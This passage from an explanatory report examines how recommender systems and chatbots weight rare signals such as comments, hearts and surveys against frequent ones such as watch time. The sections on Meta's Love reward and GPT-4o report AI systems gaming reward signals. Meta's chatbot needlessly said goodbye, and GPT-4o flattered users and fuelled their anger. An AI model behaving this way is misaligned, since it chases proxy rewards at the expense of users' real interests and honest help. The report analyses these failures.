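3. The system trains one new policy to match all the improved policies as closely as possible, with a further limit on the total change.

The formula in step 2 resembles Kuaishou's, but it starts from the current policy instead of a finished auxiliary one. The designer expresses preferences through the limits ε_k. A signal with a larger limit can move the policy further in each round.

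Since the system calculates η_k from the limit, the units of the reward don't matter. If every reward for one signal becomes 20 times larger, η_k also becomes 20 times larger, and the ratio in the exponential stays the same. Abdolmaleki and colleagues showed this with a choice among three actions. After they multiplied one reward by 20, the fixed-weight policy switched to the best action for that reward, even with weights meant to favor the other reward, while MO-MPO's choices didn't change.

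The same experiment illustrates the earlier point about mixtures. With fixed weights, training soon put all the probability on one action. As Abdolmaleki and colleagues instead varied one of MO-MPO's limits, the policy went from always choosing one action, through a range of mixtures, to always choosing another.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MO-MPO on two tasks that combined a sparse reward with a frequent penalty. A simulated robotic hand earned 1 point for pressing a block hard enough or turning a dial to its target, and lost points for hitting objects at speed. They trained many policies with different preferences and measured how much of the space of possible trade-offs the policies covered. MO-MPO scored slightly higher than fixed weights, with 16.4 against 16.2 on the block and 15.4 against 14.4 on the dial. The gap was much larger on a running task with a dense energy penalty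 multiplied by ten, where MO-MPO's score was 2.7 times that of fixed weights. The method therefore seems to help mainly with differences in scale.

The fixed-weight version in these tests already had a separate critic for each signal. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues gave it a single critic instead, its score on the running task fell by more than 90%. This is further evidence from robotics for using separate critics.

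For comments, MO-MPO carries the same risk as dividing by a small spread, because it uses each signal's full limit even when the differences in Q_k are tiny and mostly error. The limits also don't guarantee a minimum return, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues regard as an advantage because designers often can't say in advance what minimum is reasonable.

### Merging specialized language models

*SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applies a two-stage approach to language models. Its main test used the same kind of tool-calling task as the GDPO experiments, with a dense reward for accuracy and a yes-or-no reward for format. An untrained model rarely gets the format right, so the format reward provides no learning signal in most groups of answers.

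The first stage used GDPO to train two "teacher" models from the same starting point. One was trained with a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on format, and the other with the weights reversed. In the second stage, a "student" model wrote its own answers, and at every token, training moved its next-token probabilities toward the average of the two teachers' probabilities. The student also continued to learn from both rewards, weighted equally.

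The teachers play a role similar to that of Kuaishou's auxiliary policy. The format reward provides no useful signal from a failed answer, but the format teacher can still indicate at each token what a correctly formatted answer would contain. Once the student succeeds occasionally, some groups contain both successes and failures, and the reward itself can guide training in the teacher's place.

An average keeps any option that at least one teacher strongly favors, whereas Kuaishou's geometric mean suppresses options that any one policy rejects. Wang and colleagues also keep using the rewards, but Kuaishou's second stage has no reward for interactions, so it can't learn anything about them that the auxiliary policy missed. In a separate test of helpfulness and harmlessness on a 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues' method scored 5.54 with imitation alone and 5.64 with the rewards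 included, while the two teachers scored 5.50 and 5.52.

These are the tool-calling results for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column comes from a separate set of tool-use problems:

| Model | Accuracy reward | Correct format | Other tool-use problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 1.761 | 8.8% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy teacher | 1.779 | 1.2% | 80.9% |
| Format teacher | 1.771 | 97.5% | 80.2% |
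| Merged student | 1.765 | 97.5% | 87.1% |

The format teacher had already reached 97.5% on format, so merging didn't cause the rise from 8.8%. That teacher was trained on a weighted sum with more weight on the rare signal, and its accuracy was slightly higher than the student's. In this case, a better weight solved the original problem without lowering accuracy, and merging contributed only the improvement on other problems.

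The sparse reward was also less of an obstacle for a larger model. Plain GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter model reached 97.5% on format, the same as the merged student, and a slightly higher accuracy reward (1.783 against 1.763). The main test set has only 80 prompts, so differences of one or two answers mean little. The 8.8% baseline may also be unusually low, since a Qwen model of the same size produced the correct format 81% of the time in the earlier GDPO experiments on tool calling.

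The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that learned from separate teachers for areas such as mathematics and coding, with each prompt going to the teacher for its subject. In most areas, the model matched or beat the best teacher. Watch time and comments can't be divided this way because both concern the same view. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) comes closer to this case because it has several teachers evaluate the same text and uses their agreement to decide which tokens get credit.

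### Would a plain weighted sum do as well?

The format teacher's success supports a broader objection to complicated methods. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared a plain sum of losses with several specialized methods for training one network on many tasks, such as removing conflicts between the tasks' gradients or rebalancing the gradients' sizes. In tests on image recognition and simulated robot manipulation, no specialized method consistently beat the plain sum when it had the usual safeguards against overfitting and unstable training.

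The plain sum was also much faster to train. With 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours, while three of the specialized methods took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues didn't tune the weights, but they cite a concurrent review in which Xin and colleagues argue that tuned weights can match the specialized methods.

These results don't settle the question for rare rewards. Each robot task had its own reward, and the network never had to weigh a frequent and a rare signal for the same action. Kurin and colleagues also normalized the rewards, and they believe that earlier work reported poor results for the plain sum because it skipped this step. The plain sum did handle a tenfold difference in loss size well in one image test, but the smaller loss still arrived on every example, so it wasn't a rare signal. Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that plain sums may do worse in other settings.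 Their comparison also didn't include constraints or two-stage training.

Still, given this objection, a fair test of the two-stage method would compare it with a mixture whose weight has been tuned well. Kuaishou compared it with mixtures whose weight may have been far from the best one. With a single rare signal, tuning that weight should take about as many training runs as tuning the pull toward an auxiliary policy.

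Cai and colleagues point out that tuning a separate weight for each signal takes many more training runs as signals are added. Trying every combination of five values for four signals takes 625 runs. The two-stage method with a shared λ takes nine, four to train the auxiliary policies and five to tune λ. But a designer could instead scale the four rare signals to have equal spread, add them up and tune one weight for the total, which takes five runs. Cai and colleagues don't report trying this.

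## Can the rare signal be made frequent by predicting it?

Kuaishou's auxiliary policy gave every video a score, even on the hundreds of views between comments. A more direct way to get such a score is to train a model that predicts the chance of a comment, p(s, a), and put the prediction in the reward in place of the event:

r = l + λp(s, a)

With λ = 10, a 12-second view of a clip with a predicted 0.36% chance of a comment gets a reward of 12.036 seconds, whether or not this viewer comments. If the predictions are exactly right, the average reward for each video in each state stays the same, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policy does not change.

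### How much of a comment is chance?

The variance of a yes-or-no event has two parts:

Var(i) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part is chance variation, which remains even if the probability is known. The second is variation in the probability itself from one view to the next. Suppose half of all views have no chance of a comment and the other half have a chance of 0.48%, so the average is KuaiRand's 0.24%. Then

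E[p(1 − p)] = 0.5 × 0.0048 × 0.9952 = 0.002388

Var(p) = 0.0024² = 0.000006

so about 99.8% of the variance is chance. An exact prediction removes that part and keeps the rest, which includes everything the choice of video can affect. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed the same substitution for noisy rewards in general, training the critic on an estimated reward instead of the observed one.

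How much this helps depends on the weight. Take the earlier example of two clips with equal watch times, one of which gets three times as many comments. These are the views of each clip that the system needs to tell them apart:

| λ (seconds per comment) | With real comments | With exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,128,000 | 3,125,000 |
| 307 | 6,600 | 3,300 |

At λ = 10, predicting comments helps very little because nearly all the noise comes from watch time. The system has to predict watch time as well to remove that noise. Prediction also doesn't change the exchange rate between comments and watch time. When viewers watch football for 14 seconds and cooking for 12, the policy still prefers cooking only if a comment is worth more than 833 seconds of watch time.

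### Where do the predictions come from?

The exact predictions in the table would have to be learned from the same few comments. A predictor that estimated each clip separately would need about as many views as before, but it can learn from fewer views if it also uses data from similar clips, similar viewers and the frequent signals. For example, *ROLeR* (2024), a method for training recommenders on logged data, attributes inaccurate reward predictions to sparse feedback and corrects each user's predicted reward with the feedback of similar users.

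A predictor's errors are also harder to remove than random variation, which averages out over many views, because the same prediction error repeats every time. The policy is also trained to pick the highest predictions, which tend to be overestimates. Suppose 1,000 clips all have a true comment rate of 0.24%, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. The highest prediction will be about 0.40%, so a policy that picks that clip will appear to raise the comment rate by two thirds, even though the true rate stays the same.

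Retraining on new views can correct this, because the policy shows the overrated clip often and the predicted comments don't appear. But an underrated clip may stay underrated, because the policy rarely shows it.

### Predicted survey answers

Google researchers tried predicting answers to satisfaction surveys, which are rarer than comments. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform that asks people to rate something they recently watched or read from 1 to 5. About 2% respond, and roughly one in thousands of engagement signals comes with an answer. The paper doesn't name the platform, but the researchers started from a recommender that Chen, Beutel and colleagues had built for YouTube (*Top-K Off-Policy Correction*, 2018). That recommender uses REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that scores actions by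 the observed return, without a critic.

They added a small network that predicts the probability that a user would give a rating of 4 or 5. Its inputs are the policy network's internal representations of users and items, which the plentiful engagement data help to train. Training the small network doesn't change these representations. The reward is engagement multiplied by the predicted probability, or zero if that probability is below 0.75. For 20 seconds of engagement, a prediction of 0.9 gives a reward of 18, and a prediction of 0.7 gives zero. Without the cutoff, unsatisfying engagement fell but satisfying engagement didn't rise significantly.

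Multiplying avoids choosing λ, but it still trades one signal against the other according to their proportional differences. If Kuaishou multiplied watch time by the predicted comment rate, the cooking clip would easily outscore the football clip, because its comment rate is three times as high and its watch time is only 14% lower. Multiplying by predicted satisfaction has a milder effect, because predicted satisfaction was above 0.5 for most items and so varies much less in proportion.

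A later version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports a live test of over a month against the same recommender with an engagement-only reward. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant. However, these two metrics depend on another model's predictions of survey answers. Real behavior is better evidence:

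| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The predictor neither used nor predicted likes, dislikes or dismissals, so their improvement suggests that the policy did more than exploit the predictor's errors. The test did not include a policy trained on the raw survey answers. Christakopoulou and colleagues say that adding those answers directly would be ineffective, but they report no experiment on it.

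Facebook uses a similar prediction to rank its short videos, but in a ranking formula rather than as a reward for reinforcement learning. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which viewers rate how well a video matches their interests. The model that predicts their answers takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. It classified answers correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the previous rule. In tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%.

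Both predictors draw on frequent signals. In the Google study, adding the time spent on an item made the predictions considerably more accurate. But a rare signal predicted this way may partly repeat the frequent one it is supposed to balance.

Kuaishou has even fewer survey answers, fewer than one per 10,000 views, because it shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of views and people click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) object that predictors trained separately and offline can't keep adapting to new answers. They instead give the survey its own parameters inside the ranking model and update them as answers arrive.

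### Predicting when users will love a chatbot's answer

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, and they do so on about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million conversations to predict these reactions. Of the training examples, 10% had a heart, far more than in real traffic.

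They then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted Love. The model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. Comparing the answers required predicted reactions, because a real user sees only one answer. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three separate tasks instead of three terms in one answer's reward.

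The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Three versions, which differed in the weight on Love, each answered at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on Love | Average predicted score | Real Love rate | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 (+18%) | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 (+33%) | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

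That is about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence intervals for the two gains are roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%, so both predicted increases are consistent with the real ones. Users gave more hearts, and there was no clear sign in the test that the predicted and real signals diverged, even at the higher weight.

At a weight of 0.3, the model also sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The predictor learned this pattern, so it scored goodbyes higher even though they don't make an answer better.

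The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. Even if the word itself doubled the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of answers would raise the Love rate by only about 2%. Han and colleagues found the main change was a more cheerful tone, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. So an accurate predictor doesn't help if the rare signal is an incomplete measure of what the designers want. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted Love only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, much like the conditional length reward in the math experiments.

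They also report a correlation of 0.95 between predicted scores and real Love rates across ten earlier models. None of those models had been trained on the Love score, so the correlation shows that the predictor can compare ordinary models, but not whether it stays accurate once a model is trained to score highly.

### Predicted purchases

Shopping sites have a similar problem with purchases. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that chooses settings for the recommendation pipeline of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, such as which sources of products to use. During training, the system builds lists of products that no shopper sees. The MARS team at first scored each list by how well it matched what the shopper clicked on, added to the cart or bought over the next two days. With this method, 26% of the settings they tried scored zero, and in 52% of requests all the candidates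 tied.

A learned model of clicks and purchases reduced both figures to below 0.1%. It estimates the chance of a purchase as the chance of a click times the chance of a purchase after a click, so it can learn part of the estimate from the more frequent clicks. Breaking ties is weak evidence that the scores are informative, since random numbers would break them too. Better evidence is that, on later data, the model ranked a random clicked item above a random unclicked one 76% of the time and, among clicked items, a purchased one above an unpurchased one 81% of the time. In two-week live tests, sales rose by up to 7.34%, but the tests covered the whole system and don't isolate the effect of the reward.

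Another option is to predict a more frequent signal in place of the rare one. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, wanted ads that lead to purchases but trained their reward model on click rates because purchases were so sparse. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, the click rate was 6.7% higher than with a model that imitated selected ads. Whether purchases also rose depends on how closely they follow clicks.

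None of these live tests compares a predicted rare signal with the same signal observed directly. Kuaishou's test of OneRec-V2 comes closest, but its reward-model and real-feedback groups differed in their goals as well as their sources of reward. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* gives two practical reasons to prefer real feedback: a policy can exploit a reward model's errors, and Kuaishou could generate and score new candidates for only 1% of users.

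### What happens when the predictor stays fixed?

Drift is clearer in offline experiments. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source recommender built on a language model, added the scores of a fixed conventional recommender to the reward. The reward kept rising while the recommendations became less accurate.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, looked for the cause using Amazon shopping data. They compared a reward for naming the item that the shopper actually chose next, which is sparse, with a fixed model's score for every suggestion, which is dense. The hit rate is the share of shoppers whose next item appears among the top ten suggestions. "First items" counts the different products that the system ranked first for at least one shopper:

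| Reward | Beauty: hit rate | Beauty: first items | Sports: hit rate | Sports: first items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.51% | 1,317 | 4.73% | 840 |
| Real next item | 8.76% | 1,659 | 4.95% | 788 |
| Predicted score | 8.43% | 837 | 4.18% | 169 |
| Each item's average score | 3.18% | 32 | 3.06% | 15 |
| Predicted score minus item average | 8.13% | 1,830 | 4.33% | 699 |

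The sparse real reward gave more accurate recommendations than the dense predicted one. Its runs also used a higher learning rate, but it was still more accurate in two further comparisons with equal rates, by 0.4 points on Beauty and 0.05 on Sports.

The predicted score also made the recommendations much less varied, even though the fixed model put 3,407 different items first across shoppers when it ranked the Beauty catalog directly. Some items score well with nearly all shoppers, and learning which ones they are is probably easier than learning each person's tastes. Subtracting each item's average score restored most of the variety but somewhat reduced accuracy on Beauty.

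The same correction would be a mistake for a platform that wants more comments. If the cooking clip gets more comments than the football clip from every kind of viewer, its higher average is a good reason to show it, and subtracting the average would remove that reason.

### Which additions to a reward are harmless?

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which additions to the reward leave the best policy unchanged. The term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), described earlier, leaves it unchanged for any function Φ of the state, called a potential. They also proved that any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

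Klassen (2016), in slides on the same paper, recounts a well-known failure involving a simulated bicycle. The bicycle earned a reward for riding toward its goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If the reward had been based on a potential, the bicycle would have lost as much reward by riding away as it earned by riding back.

A predicted comment rate added at every view isn't a potential, because it accumulates over the session. The same is true of the Google reward, despite the words "reward shaping" in the title. But a platform could use a prediction as a potential. Let Φ(s) be λ times the number of comments the model expects in the rest of the session, with Φ set to zero once the viewer leaves, and keep the real comments in the reward:

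r = l + λi + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Now the predictor's errors can slow learning or speed it up, but they can't change which policy is best.

Adding a potential is safe, but it leaves the real comment i in the reward, along with all of its chance variation. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several common methods, adding a potential has the same effect on learning as starting with different value estimates. The prediction therefore gives the system a head start but no further information about comments. With a discount factor of 0, the added term is just −Φ(s), which is the same for every video the system could show, so it can't help the system choose.

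The guarantee also assumes that the designer has already chosen the goal. If comments were the only goal, a platform could use expected watch time as the potential, and the extra terms would guide learning without changing the best policy. If the platform also values watch time for its own sake, watch time has to be part of the reward itself. The extra terms then leave the best policy unchanged for whatever mixture the designer has chosen, even a bad one, so the theorem does not help in choosing λ.

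## How much should the rare signal count, and what if it counts too much?

Like a potential, the other remedies leave the choice of goal to the designer. They can help a system learn the intended balance, but that balance may be wrong. Suppose a platform decides that a comment should count as much as 300 seconds of watch time. The trained system may still neglect comments, as may have happened at Kuaishou, and better critics and more data can prevent that. But they can't prevent a system that learns the intended balance from filling the app with videos that start arguments.

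### Equal influence is also a price

In the running example, giving the two signals equal spread makes a comment worth 307 seconds of watch time, although it seems to favor neither signal. That value can change for reasons unrelated to what viewers want. If the app adds longer clips and the standard deviation of watch time doubles to 30 seconds, a comment becomes worth 614 seconds. A comment's value also doubles if comments become four times rarer, so each comment would count most on a platform where hardly anyone comments. That could be right if only exceptional videos get comments, but it would be wrong if the remaining comments came from a few people who comment on everything. The standard deviation is the same in both cases.

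Equal influence is still a sensible starting point, since there is little point in including a signal that has almost no influence. But it also sets how much of one signal to trade for the other, and that choice needs as much scrutiny as any other weighting.

### The weights at Twitter and X

Twitter published its exchange rates in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major social media platform had released its engagement formula before. For each post, models predicted the chance that a particular viewer would take each of ten actions, such as liking, replying or reporting. The ranking score was

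score = Σ w_k · p_k

where p_k is the predicted chance of action k and w_k is its weight.

Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each term would contribute "a near-equal amount to the score" on average, according to Twitter documentation quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*. They later adjusted the weights to improve platform metrics. Under the original rule, each weight is inversely proportional to how often people take the action. In April 2023, the weights were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, according to the marketing company PostEverywhere. If the rule still held exactly, replies would have been 27 times rarer than likes, and reports 738 times rarer.

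This rule would let the rarest actions dominate the sum if it were applied to raw events, but Twitter summed predictions, which vary much less relative to their average. If predicted likes and predicted replies both typically vary by half their average from post to post, giving them equal averages also gives them equal spread.

X, as Twitter is now named, released more of its code in January 2026, apparently without the weights, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted. The weights followed on August 13. The ranking model now makes about sixty predictions per post, including how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a programmer's walk through the code, gives a weight of 0.004 per second, which makes it possible to convert the other weights into time:

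| Predicted action | Weight, April 2023 | Weight, August 2026 | Equivalent viewing time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 125 s |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | 250 s |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 1,250 s |
| Share by copied link | not listed | 20 | 5,000 s |
| "Not interested" (2023: negative feedback) | −74 | −43.2 | −10,800 s |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −58,500 s |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that 125 seconds is coefficient arithmetic, not a behavioral exchange rate, because the contribution to a real score also depends on how the model scales its predictions. If the predictions are in plain seconds and probabilities, though, the ranking does trade one for the other at this rate. The cooking clip from the earlier example overtakes the football clip at 833 seconds per comment, so it would rank higher at 1,250.

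Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will act, but some news coverage treated the weights as points for each action. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, listed a copied link as "around 20 points". Others divided the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The average chance of a report is over a thousand times lower than that of a like, so reports contribute less than half as much to the average score as likes do (468/1,000), despite having the largest weight in the table.

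*X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the release, reports that a comment in the code also says the weights combine how much X values an action with how often people take it. If people copy links a fortieth as often as they like posts, a weight of 20 gives the two actions equal average contributions. If they copy links a tenth as often, copied links contribute four times as much as likes, which suggests that X values them more. Outsiders can't tell which is true without the average rates, and even X's engineers could lose track of which part of a weight reflects a judgment about value.

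The weights also keep changing. Peter Mick, who follows the code releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the "not interested" penalty rose from 43.2 in August to 47.52 in late September, 52.272 in mid-October and 55.72 by early December. The first two increases are exactly 10%, so they look more like manual adjustments than new measurements of how often people press the button. Over the same months the weight on a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

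### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

Facebook deliberately shifted weight from time spent to interaction. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *The Wall Street Journal*'s *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, used internal documents to describe the point system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by factors that depended on how close the two people were.

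Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were changing their posts to suit the new rules. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The researchers also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health topics.

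The weight on the "angry" reaction has the clearest history. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *The Washington Post*'s *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, traced it through the same documents. Facebook first gave it five times the weight of a like, the same as the other reactions. The company lowered it to four in 2018, to 1.5 in 2020 and to zero that September, after its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. When the weight reached zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall.

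This is better evidence than the Polish party's estimate, because Facebook changed a weight and measured the effect. Facebook had no trouble learning which posts would make people angry, but the result also shows that a rare signal can have plenty of influence and still be a poor guide.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A chatbot can have the same problem. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and users soon complained that it agreed with everything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

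The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI judged that the changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward can do this even if the weight on the old one stays the same. By the correlation formula from MO-GRPO, adding an unrelated second reward of equal spread lowers the first reward's correlation with the advantage from 1 to 0.71. If the two rewards tend to disagree, with a correlation of −0.5, the first reward's correlation with the advantage falls to 0.5. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or the spread of its rewards, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

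It is less clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI said only that these changes may have contributed. Restoring the old model undid all of them at once. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs reward, and it has published no such comparison. Its account is not experimental evidence, but it deserves considerable weight as the informed judgment of people who could see the training data.

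Even if the thumbs signal were the cause, there would be two possible explanations. The signal may have been useful but weighted too heavily, in which case lowering the weight would have been enough. Or people may press thumbs-up more often when a model agrees with them, in which case even a small weight pushes the model toward flattery. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation, which suggests that the second explanation is at least plausible.

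OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some expert testers felt the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because users reacted favorably in a live comparison. That comparison measured the same kind of quick reaction that the new reward had trained the model to get from users, so a good result was almost guaranteed, even though a live test is normally the best evidence available.

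OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the incident, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That seems right, but the better signal is also rarer, which brings back the problem of balancing rare and frequent signals. A person reacts to many single answers for each time they judge whether a month with the product was worthwhile.

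### What does a reply show about the reader?

The usual argument for giving explicit acts such as comments a high weight is that people have to decide to do them, whereas viewing time can accumulate while someone isn't paying attention. The effort of writing a reply makes it good evidence that the post mattered to the reader, but much weaker evidence that the reader was glad to see it.

A recent study of X shows the difference. Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that runs from humility to hedonism, and scored the posts in each person's feeds against the same list (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

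Replies seem to be where the clash enters. Epstein told 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that replying was the act that showed a meaningful gap between people's values and the content they engaged with. Only 6.8% of interactions were replies. But X's published weights count a reply ten times as much as a like. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would make up 42% of the weighted total:

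(6.8 × 5) / (6.8 × 5 + 93.2 × 0.5) = 0.42

If the others were all reposts, the share would be 27%. A rare signal with a large weight can therefore shape a feed.

The study doesn't show that the reply weight caused the mismatch. The researchers collected their data before X published these weights, which may have been different at the time, and the algorithmic feed differs from the feed of followed accounts in many other ways. A post that conflicts with someone's values also isn't always unwelcome. People may want to know what their opponents think, and Bernstein himself warns against feeds that show users only what they already agree with.

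Explicit acts also come from a minority. If 5% of viewers write all the comments, a reward for comments reflects only what that 5% like. This is the best argument for watch time, which every viewer produces on every view. But someone who watches for three hours a day produces six times as many seconds as someone who watches for half an hour, so the system still learns mostly from its heaviest users.

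Some of those heavy users may wish they watched less. Someone who means to put the phone down at eleven may still be scrolling at one in the morning. The log records two extra hours of positive reward, as it would for someone who happily watched concert videos for the same time. Raising the weight on comments wouldn't help much, because both people may have watched without commenting. Only a signal based on users' own judgments, such as a survey or a "not interested" button, has much chance of telling them apart, and even then the person has to recognize the problem and bother to answer.

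A higher weight on an explicit act gives creators more reason to provoke it. Two days after X released its weights, the marketing agency's guide advised readers to "make posts people forward". X has been building a defense, and Mick found that it now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. By X's description, the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts labeled as fishing for replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that this rule is already active, because one switch isn't in the public code. Creators can manipulate watch time too, for example by holding back the end of a story, but drawing a comment takes only a provocative question, and a group of accounts can comment on request.

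These arguments don't justify always giving one kind of signal more weight. A copied link, an angry reply and a survey answer are all rare and explicit, but they are evidence of different things about the person. A platform that adds such signals together with equal weights, as Kuaishou did with shares, downloads and comments, assumes that they mean the same thing.

### Measuring value with an anchor

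Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to work out from data what each behavior means. Their method draws on measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. It treats whether the user valued a post as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't, and it treats likes, replies and time spent as imperfect evidence about V.

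The designer can't infer V from the data alone, since any pattern of likes and replies could reflect value, anger or habit. They therefore have to pick an anchor, a behavior whose connection to value they are willing to assume. Milli and colleagues used Twitter's "See less often" option. Few people choose it, but those who do have made it fairly clear that they didn't want the post.

The simplest version of the idea needs two assumptions. People choose "See less often" only for posts they don't value, and when they don't value a post, they choose it with the same probability c whatever else they did. Then, for any other behavior b,

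P(see less | b) = c · P(V = 0 | b)

and rearranging gives

P(V = 1 | b) = 1 − P(see less | b) / c

Here is an invented example with c = 1%, so that people use the option on one in a hundred posts they don't value:

| What the viewer did | Also chose "See less often" | Estimated share of posts valued |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the post | 0.01% | 99% |
| Nothing | 0.10% | 90% |
| Replied | 0.20% | 80% |

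A like adds 9 percentage points to the estimated chance that the viewer valued the post, and a reply subtracts 10. In this example the right weight on replies is negative, but a rule based on spread or frequency would make it large and positive. The system can then maximise the estimated value instead of a hand-weighted sum.

This approach works well even when the anchor is rare, because the anchor is used only to estimate what a like or a reply usually means, not to evaluate individual videos. The platform can pool data from all its users for that estimate. The KuaiRand sample that Cai and colleagues used has about 164,000 comments. If 0.20% of them came with a request to see less, that would be about 330 requests, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5.5%. The frequent behaviors then provide an estimate of value for every view.

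The probability c is hard to know, but an error in it doesn't always change how posts are ranked. If c is 0.5% instead of 1%, the three estimates become 98%, 80% and 60%. The gaps between them all double, so a system that maximises estimated value alone would rank posts in the same order. The error matters if the platform adds estimated value to watch time, because halving c then doubles the number of seconds each behavior is worth.

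The assumption that c is the same for everyone is less safe. People who reply a lot may also use the menus a lot. If they choose "See less often" on 2% of the posts they don't value, the 0.20% in the table means that they valued 90% of the posts they replied to, the same as for posts that got no response. The negative weight on replies would then reflect only who replies, not how they felt about the posts. A designer could check this by comparing the same person's choices across posts, but most people would choose such a rare option too few times for the comparison to work.

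People who know about an anchor could also manipulate it. For example, a hostile group could ask to see less of someone they dislike. X guards against similar manipulation in its ranking. Antipov reports that the site counts a negative reaction only if the post appeared in the person's home feed, so a crowd that arrives through a shared link has little effect.

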